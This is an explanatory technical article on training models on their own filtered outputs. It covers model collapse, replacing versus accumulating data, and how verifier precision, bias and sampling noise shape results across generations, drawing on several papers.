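# Training a model on its own filtered outputs: what filtering guarantees over many generations

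## How does a model train on its own filtered outputs, and what happens without a filter?

Self-training is a family of machine-learning methods in which a model produces some of its own training data. With a language model, a developer usually collects the model's answers to many questions, discards those that fail some test, and trains the next version on the rest. This is cheaper than relying on experts, who write solutions to hard maths problems slowly, while a model can write millions of attempts in a day. The danger is that the next model learns from mistakes the test misses and makes more of them, and that this repeats in every round of training.

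How much the model degrades depends on the test used to filter its outputs, which data the developer keeps from earlier rounds, and what is measured. Most of the proofs concern statistical models far simpler than a language model. Experiments on small language and image models provide some of the evidence that the proofs don't.

### The loop on one task

For example, a model can train on its own solutions to maths problems whose correct answers are stored, so that a short program can compare the last line of each solution with the stored answer. One pass through the loop goes as follows.

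1. The developer draws a batch of problems from a pool.
2. The current model writes several solutions to each problem.
3. The program accepts a solution if its final answer matches the key, and rejects it otherwise.
4. The developer trains the next model on the accepted solutions, each paired with its problem.

The process then repeats from step 2 with the new model. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this pattern "generate-verify-retrain" in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*.

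One pass is a *generation*, or a round. Write x for an input (here a problem), y for an output (a solution), and p_t(y | x) for the probability that the model at generation t answers x with y. The *filter* F is whatever rule accepts or rejects examples before training: F(x, y) is 1 for accept and 0 for reject. The pairs that pass at generation t form the accepted set S_t. If training copied the accepted set without error, the next model would be the old one with the rejected outputs cut away and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to one:

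```
p_(t+1)(y | x) = p_t(y | x) · F(x, y) / Z_t(x)
```

Z_t(x) is the probability that a solution to x from the current model passes the filter. Training only approximates this target, because S_t is a finite sample and the fit is imperfect. The mathematical analysis of the unfiltered loop depends on these errors.

The answer key is an *outside verifier*, a filter whose information does not come from the model being trained. Proof checkers, software test suites, human graders and stronger models also count. Without an outside verifier, a developer can use a *confidence filter*, which accepts an output when the model's own score for it is high enough. The score might be the probability of the output, the model's evaluation of the output, or the share of sixteen attempts that give the same answer. The scores can come from the first model in every round (a *frozen scorer*) or from the newest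 model each round (a *moving scorer*).

Filters accept some wrong outputs and reject some correct ones. The maths program accepts a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning, and it may reject a good one that ends in 0.5 where the key has 1/2. The *acceptance rate* is a for correct outputs and b for wrong ones. The *precision* of the accepted set is the share of its examples that are correct. Precision doesn't measure which correct examples were accepted, so we need two more terms. *Input coverage* is how well the accepted examples represent all the inputs on which people will use the model. *Output coverage* is how much probability the model gives to the correct answers to a given input, including unusual ones.

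The developer also has to decide whether to keep training on old data. Under *replacement*, each generation trains only on the newest synthetic data. Under *accumulation*, it trains on all the data so far, including the real data that trained the first model. "Real" here means only that the data came from outside the loop.

### Where the method comes from

Self-training is decades older than large language models. In 1995 David Yarowsky trained a word-sense classifier on a few labelled examples and used it to label more text. He added the labels it was most confident of to the training data, refitted the classifier, and repeated the process until the labels settled. The classifier's own confidence determined which labels were kept, and its scoring changed with each refit. Dong-Hyun Lee's pseudo-labelling (2013) brought the idea to neural networks by treating the network's most probable class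 for an unlabelled image as the true label. Later variants such as FixMatch (2020) kept only labels above a confidence threshold.

STaR (2022), by Eric Zelikman and colleagues, is the best-known early version for language models. The model writes out its reasoning, the developer trains it on the reasoning that ends in the right answer, and the cycle repeats. ReST, from Google DeepMind in 2023, scores outputs with a learned reward model and raises the score required for acceptance over successive passes. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, also from 2023, is the one-pass form for maths, in which the developer samples many solutions and trains the model on the correct ones.

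DeepSeek's January 2025 report on R1, its widely used reasoning model, describes such a pass at scale. The company sampled several solutions per problem from an intermediate version of the model, kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 reasoning examples, and added about 200,000 examples of other kinds. It then started again from its base model and trained it on the combined data. R1 went through this stage only once, so it provides little evidence about what happens over many passes.

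### Without a filter, errors add up

Without a filter (F = 1 for every output), errors accumulate over generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) gives the simplest worked case. The real data follow a bell curve with unknown mean and variance 1, and "training" means estimating the mean by averaging n samples. The first model's estimate misses the true mean by a random amount with variance 1/n. The second model averages n samples drawn from the first, so its estimate misses the first model's mean by another, independent random amount with the same variance. Nothing corrects these errors, so after t generations the total error has variance t/n. With 100 samples per generation, the typical error at generation 100 is as large as the standard deviation of the real data.

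Linear regression shows the same thing with inputs and outputs, as well as the effect of accumulating data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) analyzes this case, building on earlier work by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe. The true rule is y = x·w + noise, where x has d coordinates and the noise has variance σ². The developer reuses the same m inputs, stacked in a matrix X, at every generation, so only the labels change. Each time, the current model predicts labels for X, fresh noise E_t is added, and the next model fits the noisy labels by least squares. A denotes the least-squares map from labels to weights, and ŵ_t denotes the weights at generation t.

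Under replacement, the fit at generation t sees the labels Xŵ_(t−1) + E_t. Least squares recovers the old weights exactly and adds whatever it makes of the noise. Under accumulation, the pool holds t sets of labels for the same inputs, so the fit equals the average of t separate fits. The earlier t−1 fits already average to ŵ_(t−1). The new one is ŵ_(t−1) plus fresh noise, and only one t-th of that noise gets into the average:

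```
replacement:    ŵ_t = ŵ_(t−1) + A·E_t       total error:  A·(E_1 + E_2 + … + E_t)
accumulation:   ŵ_t = ŵ_(t−1) + A·E_t / t   total error:  A·(E_1 + E_2/2 + … + E_t/t)
```

The noise terms are independent, so their variances add. When the coordinates of x are independent and standard normal, a single fit to real data has expected squared error C = σ²d/(m − d − 1). Replacement then gives an expected squared error of C·t, and accumulation gives C·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²). The sum in parentheses never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64.

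Accumulation also makes the training sets bigger, which could explain its advantage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use an intermediate regime to separate the effect of size from the effect of keeping earlier data. Generation i trains on i·m samples, the same amount as under accumulation, but all of them come from the newest model.

| Training data at generation i | Error added at generation i | Total after 10 generations | Total after 100 | Limit |
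|---|---|---|---|---|
| m newest samples (replacement) | C | 10 C | 100 C | infinite |
| i·m newest samples | C/i | 2.9 C | 5.2 C | infinite, growing like log t |
| all data so far (accumulation) | C/i² | 1.55 C | 1.63 C | 1.64 C |

More data per round slows the growth of the error, but the error stays bounded only if the old data is kept. With 10 coordinates, 100 samples per round and noise of variance 1, the first model's error is 0.11. If new data replaces the old each round, the error reaches 2.2 after 20 generations. Keeping the old data holds it below 0.19 however many generations follow.

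However, the ceiling is above C. Under accumulation, the last model is at best about as good as the first, because no information about the truth enters after round one. Xu and colleagues report a related result for replacement. In the bell-curve case, a later model always has less than a one-half chance of being closer to the truth than the first, whatever the size of the original data set. Improvement on average requires either new real data or a filter that adds information about the truth.

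### The two experiments that set the terms

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, July 2024) made the problem famous. The paper describes an early stage, in which a model loses information about the tails of the distribution, and a late stage, in which it bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variance. The early stage occurs because rare events can be missing from a sample. If an event has probability below 1/M and each generation draws M samples, the expected number of appearances per generation is less than one. Once the event fails to appear, a model that copies sample frequencies gives it probability zero, so it never comes back. The paper also proves that if a normal distribution is repeatedly refitted to a fixed number of its own samples, with each generation's data replacing the last,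 the variance shrinks to zero with probability one, while the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without bound.

Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. Fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text lowered its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 115 to 34. In later generations, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points when none of the original data was kept, but only slightly when a random tenth of it was mixed in each round.

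Gerstgrasser and colleagues attributed the damage to replacement. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A 9-million-parameter GPT-2 began with a test loss of 1.82. At generation 4 the loss was 2.39 under replacement, 2.18 under replacement with a dataset that grew to match the size of the accumulated one, and 1.74 under accumulation. By generation 10 the loss under replacement had reached 2.91. The regimes rank in the same order as in the table above, which is good evidence that the linear model captures a real effect.

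The fall to 1.74 does not fit the linear model, in which accumulating data can slow the loss of accuracy but not reverse it. A plausible reason is that each model trained for one pass over its data, so a model with four times the data also took more training steps.

Neither experiment is a purely unfiltered baseline. Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations. Gerstgrasser's team mostly used plain sampling but also tried a temperature of 0.3, which favours likely words. At that temperature, the loss rose to 5.82 by generation 4 and 9.85 by generation 10 under replacement, but stayed at 1.75 under accumulation. Beam search and low temperature both favour text that already has high probability under the model, much as a confidence filter does, so part of the published damage may come from selection rather than resampling.

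Accumulation also did less well on images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, on photographs of faces. Under replacement, every generated face eventually looked the same. Under accumulation, the test error still rose slowly, and the faces continued to differ in major features such as gender but lost glasses and accessories. A model's test error can therefore rise slowly even as the model loses details that appear in few examples.

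### When an unfiltered loop stays stable

Xu and colleagues show that a developer can discard old data instead of accumulating it, provided the synthetic sets grow fast enough from round to round. In the bell-curve case, each round adds error equal to one over its sample size, so the total error stays finite only if those reciprocals have a finite sum. The synthetic sets must therefore grow faster than in proportion to the round number. If they grow in exact proportion, the total error still increases without limit, though only logarithmically, as in the middle row of the table.

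*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) extends the accumulation result beyond regression and bell curves to a broad class of models fitted by maximum likelihood, that is, by choosing the parameters that make the data most probable. Each round adds n samples from the latest model. The result assumes, roughly, that the log-probabilities vary smoothly with the parameters near the truth and that the data are informative enough to determine the parameters. Then with high probability the model at round T stays within a constant times 1/√n of the true parameters (up to a logarithmic factor in their number), provided n is at least of the order of a power of log T. The bound does not depend on T, so it holds even as the real share of the pool falls to zero. As in regression, this works because round t moves the parameters by only about 1/t times a fresh, zero-mean error.

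Barzilai and Shamir also build cases where training fails even though all the real data are still in the pool. In one, the true distribution is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the family of models includes some with a very narrow spike somewhere between 2 and 3. The first fit is excellent but puts a small probability on the interval from 2 to 3. With constant probability, a sample of n new points includes one from that interval. Maximum likelihood then puts a tall spike on that point, which makes the second model badly wrong. Barzilai and Shamir call the construction artificial and doubt that one could build such a case unless a tiny change in parameters produced a huge change in the model. They think neural networks mostly satisfy their assumptions, at least approximately, but their theorem does not establish this for any particular network.

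In practice new real data keep arriving, mixed with synthetic data that nobody can reliably tell apart. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, settle this case for normal distributions. Let r_t be the expected real share of the batch that arrives at round t, and v_t the weight of that batch in the whole accumulated pool. The fitted distribution converges to the true one if and only if

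```
r_1·v_1 + r_2·v_2 + r_3·v_3 + …  = ∞
```

With batches of constant size, v_t shrinks like 1/t, so any fixed share of real data is enough, however small. A share that falls like 1/log t is also enough, but one that falls like 1/√t is not. At round 1,000 those two shares are about 14 and 3 per cent, so the dividing line lies between fairly ordinary values.

Convergence can be too slow to be useful, though. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the squared error of the estimated mean falls in proportion to one over the pool size, as it would with purely real data. Above half, the error falls more slowly: halving it takes 32 times as much data at 90 per cent synthetic and about 10¹⁵ times as much at 99 per cent, an unattainable amount in practice. With no new real data at all, the squared error stays between one and two times its starting value, in line with the π²/6 result.

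Turgeman and Tirer also trained an image generator repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. With every nonzero share of real images they tried, image quality stayed better than at the start. Without real images, quality never improved, but it did not deteriorate uncontrollably. When the synthetic share was large, quality eventually stopped improving. Their theory does not predict this, and they attribute it to their simple model and training procedure.

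*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) covers networks of models that train on one another's outputs. Across a wide range of settings, a model collapses if and only if data from an unstable source reach it, directly or through other models. A model can therefore train on synthetic data alone without collapsing, as long as the model supplying the data is stable. This is consistent with the other evidence that synthetic data do harm when nothing upstream keeps them stable.

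### What counts as collapse

These works define "collapse" in different ways. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions. Three concern the loss on real data: a catastrophic rise, any rise at all, or a rise without limit. Four concern the shape of the distribution. Its variance may shrink to nothing, its clusters may vanish or blur together, its tails may disappear, or the model may start producing things that the real data never contained. The eighth is a change in the scaling law, the rule for how loss falls as training data grow.

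Researchers define collapse differently, so they can draw opposite conclusions from the same result. One team trained a generator of face images on accumulating data, and the generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The team counted this as collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded that collapse had been avoided because the error had stopped rising.

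In the *Nature* paper's theorem on normal distributions, the variance shrinks to zero and the distance from the true distribution grows without bound. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the distance grows because the mean drifts away from its true value. The shrinking variance contributes only a bounded amount.

The average error across many runs can also obscure what happens in a typical one. Xu and colleagues simulated 10,000 loops that re-estimate only a variance, starting at 1 and drawing 100 samples per generation. After 500 generations, more than 70 per cent of the loops had a variance below 0.05, but the largest variance exceeded 10,000, and a few such runs are enough to raise the average error sharply. A developer runs the loop once and will most likely see the variance shrink. For this reason, Xu and colleagues define collapse by what happens with probability approaching one.

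Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that when a distribution over N equally likely outcomes is resampled D at a time, the expected number of rounds before only one outcome remains is proportional to D·log N. With web-scale data, that is far more generations of models than anyone will train. Rare outcomes disappear long before then, and Schaeffer and colleagues expect real models to lose some of their tails, though they can't say how much or how fast.

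They also dismiss replacement as unrealistic, because existing web data isn't deleted after a model is trained. This seems right for pretraining on web text, but the argument is weaker for deliberate self-training, where the developer picks the training set. STaR, for example, collects a new accepted set from the current model each round and trains the original model on it, so the self-generated data are replaced each round. Which column of the theory applies therefore depends on whether the developer replaces the earlier data, a detail that is easy to overlook in a methods section.

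### Three things a filter might promise

Without a filter, the errors of successive refits point in random directions and partly cancel. A filter that selects for a trait such as short solutions introduces a bias in the same direction every round. Xu and colleagues show that this sort of bias raises the amount of data a loop needs. If the bias of each refit shrinks only like one over the square root of the sample size, the synthetic sets must grow faster than the square of the round number, and if the bias does not shrink at all, no growth schedule helps.

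A biased filter can cause collapse even when training data accumulates across rounds. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula from earlier work for accumulation without a filter, by which a normal distribution keeps about 98 per cent of its variance in expectation with 100 samples a round. The paper also proves that if each round keeps only the samples nearest to a fixed target, the variance goes to zero whether or not old data is kept.

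So "the filter works" can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

- **Few wrong examples get through.** This is a claim about one accepted set, and precision measures it.
- **The model does not drift over many rounds.** *Drift* is a change that builds up over generations and that nobody intended. The claim concerns the whole sequence of models, and the replacement row of the table shows how an error that looks harmless in one round grows when every round repeats it.
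- **Rare inputs and rare answers survive.** This is a claim about input and output coverage, and a filter can break it without ever making a mistake. Suppose the answer key is perfect, and the model solves an easy problem in 90 per cent of its attempts and a hard one in 5 per cent. With equal numbers of attempts, the easy problem supplies eighteen accepted solutions for every one from the hard problem. All of them are correct, and the next model trains mostly on what the last one could already do.

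## What does filtering achieve in a single round?

A filter raises the share of correct examples in the training set and changes which inputs and answers the next model trains on. The gain in correctness is simple to calculate, but what the next model learns also depends on how the remaining errors are distributed, how varied the first model's answers are, and which parameters the developer trains.

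### The precision of the accepted set

Suppose that a share c of the model's outputs is correct. With acceptance rates a and b, a share c·a of all outputs is correct and accepted, and a share (1 − c)·b is wrong and accepted. Bayes' rule gives the precision of the accepted set:

```
precision = c·a / (c·a + (1 − c)·b)
```

If c = 0.6, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, then 60 of 100 outputs are correct, and the filter accepts 54 of them. It also accepts 4 of the 40 wrong ones. So 54 of the 58 accepted outputs, or 93 per cent, are correct.

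The formula is simpler when written as odds:

```
correct : wrong after filtering  =  (correct : wrong before)  ×  a/b
```

Here the odds rise from 1.5 to 13.5. The filter affects precision only through the ratio a/b, so one that accepts half as many outputs of both kinds gives the same precision and half the data. Halving b alone raises precision from 93.1 to 96.4 per cent, while raising a from 0.9 to 1 raises it only to 93.8. A developer who can easily generate more outputs therefore gains more from rejecting more wrong answers than from accepting more correct ones. Precision depends just as much on the starting odds. On problems that the model gets right 5 per cent of the time, the original filter gives a precision of only 32 per cent.

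*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) uses precision to judge language models as verifiers. If a developer resamples until the verifier accepts an answer, that answer's chance of being correct approaches the verifier's precision, so the paper defines "verifier gain" as precision minus the original model's accuracy. In the example, the gain is 33 percentage points.

However, averages for a and b can hide large differences between tasks. In *VerifierBench* (2026), which evaluates answer-checking programs written by language models, 88 to 96 per cent of false rejections came from programs that rejected every answer to their task.

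### How many wrong labels can training tolerate?

At a precision of 93 per cent, 7 in every hundred accepted examples are wrong. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which these wrong examples do no harm. In its main example, each input is a point from one of two overlapping clouds (a Gaussian mixture), centred at μ and −μ, and the correct label identifies the cloud. The inputs come from the true distribution, but an existing model supplies the labels and gets a share p = 1 − c of them wrong. A filter accepts or rejects each labelled point, independently of the others, and the next model, a linear classifier, trains on the accepted points.

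As the number of examples goes to infinity, the result depends on which side of a threshold p falls:

```
p* = 1 / (1 + b/a)

p < p*:  the next model matches the best possible classifier on every input
p > p*:  the next model gives the opposite label on every input
```

Rearranging p < p* gives (1 − p)·a > p·b, which means accepted right labels must outnumber accepted wrong ones, so the precision must exceed one half. Without a filter, a = b and the old model must be wrong less than half the time. A filter with a = 0.9 and b = 0.1 raises that limit to 90 per cent, and a perfect filter raises it to 100 per cent.

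A simple average shows why a bare majority of correct labels is enough. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and we average the accepted inputs after multiplying each by its label. If the errors are unrelated to where a point lies within its cloud, a correctly labelled point contributes μ on average and a mislabelled one contributes −μ. The mean is therefore (2 × precision − 1)·μ, which points in the same direction as μ whenever precision exceeds 50 per cent. At 93 per cent precision it is 0.86μ, and the shorter length doesn't matter because a linear classifier needs only the direction. Unlimited data removes the remaining random error.

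The argument holds only if wrong labels cancel against right ones. If all the accepted errors were on one type of problem, a flexible model could learn the wrong answer to that type while overall precision stayed at 93 per cent. Open-ended tasks also have many possible wrong answers, which may not cancel in this way.

The abrupt jump from failure to perfection also depends on unlimited data. In *Maximizing the Potential of Synthetic Data*, El Firdoussi, Seddik and colleagues (2024) let the number of input features grow in proportion to the number of examples, and found that performance then changes smoothly with the share of wrong labels. In Feng and colleagues' own simulations with finite data, the classifier trained with one imperfect verifier performed best at around 10,000 accepted examples and got worse with more, since extra data can't remove a filter's bias.

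### Two early experiments

Feng and colleagues tested the idea on a small transformer that predicts the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 symmetric matrices. After training on 200,000 solved examples, it came within 1 per cent of the true answer on 20 per cent of matrices and within 2 per cent on 67 per cent.

The model could produce better answers than the ones it scored as most probable. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was within 1 per cent of the truth for 60 per cent of matrices. Picking the candidate with the highest probability under the model met that standard for only 19 per cent of matrices, slightly worse than generating a single answer. An outside verifier therefore had room to improve on the model's own selection.

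A new transformer trained on 10 million unfiltered answers, fifty times the size of the original training set, performed worse than the model that generated them. A perfect filter, which kept only answers within 1 per cent of the correct one, nearly doubled accuracy at that tolerance. Feng and colleagues' conference poster describes a version in which they generated 12 million answers, kept the roughly 20 per cent that passed the filter, and raised accuracy at 2 per cent tolerance from 67 to 95 per cent.

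Feng and colleagues also weakened the filter, so that it accepted every correct answer but let through a fixed share of wrong ones. With 10 million examples, the new model overtook the old one at a p* of about 0.65, which they regard as the predicted transition. The match is loose, since the old model was wrong on about 80 per cent of matrices at 1 per cent tolerance, which puts the theorem's transition near 0.80. At 0.65, only about a third of the accepted answers were correct. But beating the old model is easier than being perfect, and an answer that misses by 1.5 per cent is still informative, unlike a flipped label.

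Their other experiment used Llama-2-7B, a language model from 2023, to summarize news articles. They fine-tuned it on an eighth of a set of 307,000 articles with human-written summaries, had it summarize all the articles, and compared several ways of choosing which of its summaries to train on. They measured quality by word overlap with the human summaries.

- A perfect verifier, which chose the summaries with the most overlap, did best. Training on the top eighth of generated summaries beat training on the entire human-written set.
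- Llama-3, fine-tuned to write better summaries than the generator, was hardly better than random selection when it chose the summaries it found most predictable.
- The generator's own choice, made in the same way, produced a better model than the generator.

Being good at a task is evidently different from being good at judging another model's attempts at it. The values of a and b depend on how a verifier's errors relate to the generator's. Feng and colleagues measured p* before training, and it correctly ranked these verifiers. They attribute the success of self-selection to the articles rather than the summaries, because the generator chose from a much larger pool of articles than it had trained on and tended to choose ones that were easy to learn from.

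### What the filter adds and what it distorts

Feng and colleagues treat the old model's mistakes as random label flips, whereas Yi and colleagues study a model whose mistakes all come from errors in its estimated parameters. In their setup, the data follow a linear model, y = x·θ* + noise, and the first model estimates θ* from real data.

Their verifier is a ball of plausible parameters with centre θ_c and radius r. The ball contains the truth, but its centre may be some distance away, and that distance is the verifier's bias. The verifier accepts an example (x, y) if some parameter vector in the ball could roughly explain it:

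```
|y − x·θ_c|  ≤  r·‖x‖ + allowance for noise
```

The developer sees only the yes-or-no answer, not the centre or the radius. For their proof, Yi and colleagues choose synthetic inputs along perpendicular directions, which splits the regression into separate problems, each of estimating a single mean.

In the earlier example of a bell curve with variance 1, the first model estimates the mean from n₀ real samples, with expected squared error 1/n₀. The model then generates new samples around its estimate, the verifier accepts those within a fixed interval, and the second estimate is the average of n₁ accepted samples. If the first estimate is too high, more of the generated samples fall above the interval, and rejecting them brings the average back down.

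The resulting error has three main parts (a smaller cross term is left out here):

```
error of retrained model  ≈  m₂/n₁  +  m₂²/n₀  +  m₁²
```

m₁ is how far the mean of the real bell curve moves when the curve is cut off at the ends of the verifier's interval, and m₂ (always below 1) is how much variance remains. The *synthetic variance*, m₂/n₁, is the random error from averaging a finite number of accepted samples. The *verification variance*, m₂²/n₀, is what remains of the first model's random error after filtering. The *verification bias*, m₁², comes from an off-centre interval. Generating more data reduces only the synthetic variance.

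With 100 real samples the first model's expected squared error is 0.0100. The table gives the error after one round with 10,000 accepted samples.

| Interval | Distance of its centre from the true mean | Synthetic variance | Verification variance | Verification bias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| centre ± 1 | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.0008 | 0 | 0.0009 |
| centre ± 1 | 0.1 | 0.00003 | 0.0008 | 0.0050 | 0.0059 |
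| centre ± 1 | 0.2 | 0.00003 | 0.0008 | 0.0201 | 0.0210 |
| centre ± 2 | 0.2 | 0.00008 | 0.0059 | 0.0021 | 0.0080 |

An unbiased verifier cuts the error by a factor of eleven without any new real data, because each of its yes-or-no judgments gives information about the true mean. If the verifier has a bias of 0.2, the retrained model's error is twice the original's. Loosening the biased verifier so that it accepts a wider interval makes it useful again, because a wider interval distorts the average less.

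The theorem for regression has the same form, with one set of terms for each direction. The retrained model beats the original when the verifier's bias is small and the accepted sample is large enough that the reduction in variance outweighs the bias. Yi and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with eight coefficients, 100 real examples and 800 synthetic ones, where retraining helped when the bias was small and hurt when it was large.

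A verifier's bias doesn't shrink as the first model improves. With 1,000 real samples instead of 100, the first model's error is 0.001, and even the verifier with a bias of 0.1 would make it worse. The same verifier can help a weak model and harm a strong one, which matters for a loop that improves its model each round. Yi and colleagues also prove that repeated rounds draw the model to the verifier's centre.

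### Why some randomness helps

Stricter filtering can do harm even when the verifier has no bias, as Sheen and Zhou (2026) find in *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification*. They also use linear regression, but their verifier is an oracle that accepts an answer exactly when it lies within δ of the true value.

The first model estimates d coefficients from n real examples, so its predictions are typically off by about √(d/n). It answers m new queries, adding random noise with standard deviation τ to each prediction. Sheen and Zhou compare this noise to a language model's sampling temperature, which controls how much its answers vary. The next model trains on the accepted answers, updating either all its coefficients (full fine-tuning) or only some of them (partial fine-tuning).

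Suppose the true answer to a query is 10, the model predicts 10.1, and δ = 0.05. Without noise, the model always answers 10.1 and the oracle always rejects it. With τ = 0.2, the noise sometimes cancels enough of the model's error to bring the answer between 9.95 and 10.05. This happens about 18 per cent of the time, and the filter keeps those answers. They are almost evenly spread across such a narrow window, so they average about 10.002.

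When δ is well below τ, filtering multiplies the model's error on a query by about δ²/(3τ²), so the squared error shrinks in proportion to (δ/τ)⁴. With too much noise, however, fewer answers pass and the accepted sample has a larger random error. In simulations with d = 20 and n = 2,000, the error was lowest at an intermediate noise level, and nearly deterministic answers left it close to its original value of d/n = 0.01.

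The full results for one round depend on the relative sizes of δ, τ and √(d/n). Those below are for full fine-tuning, ignore constant factors and assume that enough examples pass the filter.

| Setting | Error inherited from the first model | New random error |
|---|---|---|
| no filter | d/n | dτ²/m |
| loose threshold: δ above √(d/n) | (d/n) · min(1, (δ/τ)⁴) | dτ · min(δ, τ)/m |
| tight threshold, large noise: δ < √(d/n) < τ | (d/n) · (δ/τ)⁴ | dδτ/m |
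| tight threshold, moderate noise: δ < τ < √(d/n) | (d/n) · (δ/τ)⁴ | (dδ/m) · √(d/n) · (1 + 1/(nτ²)) |
| little noise: τ < δ < √(d/n) | d/n | (dτ²/(mδ)) · √(d/n) · (1 + 1/(nδ²)) |

The first row is the unfiltered case, in which new error adds to the old. Even a loose threshold can help if the noise is larger than the threshold. In the last row the filter hardly helps, even though every accepted answer is within δ of the truth.

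This happens because the filter chooses queries rather than correcting answers. With τ = 0.01, the query in the example would almost never yield an accepted answer, and the accepted set would be mostly queries on which the model was already within about 0.05. Training on those answers teaches the model what it already predicts. Such queries also vary little in the direction in which the model's coefficients are wrong, so they contain little information about how to correct the coefficients. The factors 1 + 1/(nτ²) and 1 + 1/(nδ²) in the table measure this loss of information. A language model that gives nearly the same answer every time would plausibly face a similar problem, because the filter can drop the questions the model gets wrong but has no better answers to select.

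### When a tighter threshold does harm

If the developer trains only k of the d coefficients, the other d − k keep their original errors. The oracle judges the whole answer, so an accepted answer can be almost exactly right. But the trained coefficients have to fit what is left after subtracting the frozen coefficients' contribution, which is still off by about √((d − k)/n). Tightening the threshold doesn't reduce this error, and it leaves fewer examples to average it over.

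With a tight threshold and large noise, the new random error under partial fine-tuning is of the order of

```
(kτ/m) · ( δ + (d − k)/(nδ) )
```

The δ term falls as the threshold tightens, while (d − k)/(nδ) rises. The two are equal at δ = √((d − k)/n), which is about 0.07 when half of 20 coefficients are frozen and n = 2,000. A threshold ten times tighter than this makes their sum about five times as large. Because of this trade-off, error in simulations first falls and then rises as the threshold tightens. Part of the inherited error also remains however strict the filter is. Full fine-tuning avoids the trade-off because it has no frozen coefficients, and repeated rounds can then shrink the initial error geometrically.

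Sheen and Zhou also used real data, a set of sentence pairs whose similarity people had rated from 0 to 5. They fitted a linear model with 762 features to 2,048 rated pairs, generated noisy ratings for other pairs, and accepted those close to the human rating. Test error was lowest at an intermediate acceptance threshold, for both full and partial fine-tuning, and at an intermediate noise level.

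The U-shape under full fine-tuning needs an explanation beyond frozen coefficients. Human ratings are noisy, and a strict threshold leaves few pairs for fitting 762 coefficients. When Sheen and Zhou held the number of accepted pairs at 3,048, a tight threshold with intermediate noise did best. This suggests that a shortage of data caused much of the harm from strict filtering. A developer who tightens a filter should therefore expect to generate more outputs, and may still hit a limit if most of the model is frozen.

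### Good labels do not guarantee a good next model

Even a filter that removes every wrong label leaves errors in the inputs. In El Firdoussi and colleagues' analysis, the generator also produces the inputs, using the mean and covariance (the spread and correlations) of a finite real sample. With 500 features and 50,000 real examples, the estimated variances along the main directions lie between about 0.8 and 1.2, where the true value is 1. With only 500 examples, they range from about 0 to 4. El Firdoussi and colleagues show that this mismatch lowers the next classifier's accuracy even when the filter checks every label perfectly, because a label can be right for an input that real data would rarely contain.

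The starting point of training matters too. Feng and colleagues used rejection sampling to select a million eigenvalue examples from the generator's answers, then trained a new transformer and fine-tuned four existing ones on them. The table gives accuracy at 2 per cent tolerance.

| Model trained on the accepted examples | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| the generator itself | 66% | 61.8% |
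| another model of similar accuracy | 62% | 72.9% |
| a much better model | 93% | 82.1% |
| a much worse model | 4% | 66.3% |
| a new model, trained from scratch | – | 72.1% |

The generator got worse after training on its own filtered answers, while a different model that started at almost the same accuracy gained eleven points from training on them. Neither the precision of the accepted set nor the models' starting accuracy can explain the difference. This may be because the filtered answers mostly repeat patterns the generator has already learned, but contain something new for a model that makes different errors.

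## Where does an outside verifier lead the model after many rounds?

One round of filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a/b. If the next model reproduces the accepted outputs in exactly the same proportions, it starts the following round with the improved odds, and the filter multiplies them by a/b again. Let c_t be the share of correct outputs at generation t. Then

```
c_t / (1 − c_t)  =  (a/b)^t  ×  c_0 / (1 − c_0)
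```

Suppose 20 per cent of a model's outputs are correct, and the filter accepts 90 per cent of correct outputs and 30 per cent of wrong ones. The odds that an output is correct start at 0.25 and triple each round, to 0.75, 2.25 and 6.75. Over these three rounds, the share of correct outputs rises to 43, 69 and 87 per cent.

Only 43 per cent of the first accepted set is correct. In Feng and colleagues' classification example, the next model learned the opposite of every label when precision was below one half. A model that copies proportions doesn't have this problem, because 43 per cent is still better than 20 per cent.

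The direction in which accuracy moves depends only on whether a exceeds b. If the two rates are swapped, accuracy falls from 87 per cent to 69, 43 and then 20 per cent. If they are equal, accuracy stays the same, apart from random error.

### When the filter repeats its mistakes

The recursion assumes that a and b stay constant, which requires the filter's errors to be independent from one round to the next. Many filters don't meet this condition. An answer-checking program, for example, gives the same output the same verdict every time. If it accepts 30 per cent of wrong outputs, it will accept those same outputs in every round, and they are the only wrong outputs left after the first. Both a and b are then 1, and further filtering changes nothing.

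More generally, suppose the filter accepts output y with probability F(x, y). After t rounds of exact fitting,

```
p_t(y | x)  is proportional to  p_0(y | x) · F(x, y)^t
```

In the long run, only the outputs with the highest acceptance probability remain. The table compares three filters that all start with a = 0.9 and b = 0.3. The filter in the last column accepts each correct output with probability 0.9, but it always accepts one kind of wrong output, which makes up one in eighty of the wrong outputs.

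| Round | Fresh mistakes each round | Same verdict every time | Fresh mistakes plus a small blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| 3 | 87% | 43% | 83% |
| 5 | 98% | 43% | 91% |
| 10 | over 99% | 43% | 87% |
| 30 | over 99% | 43% | 46% |

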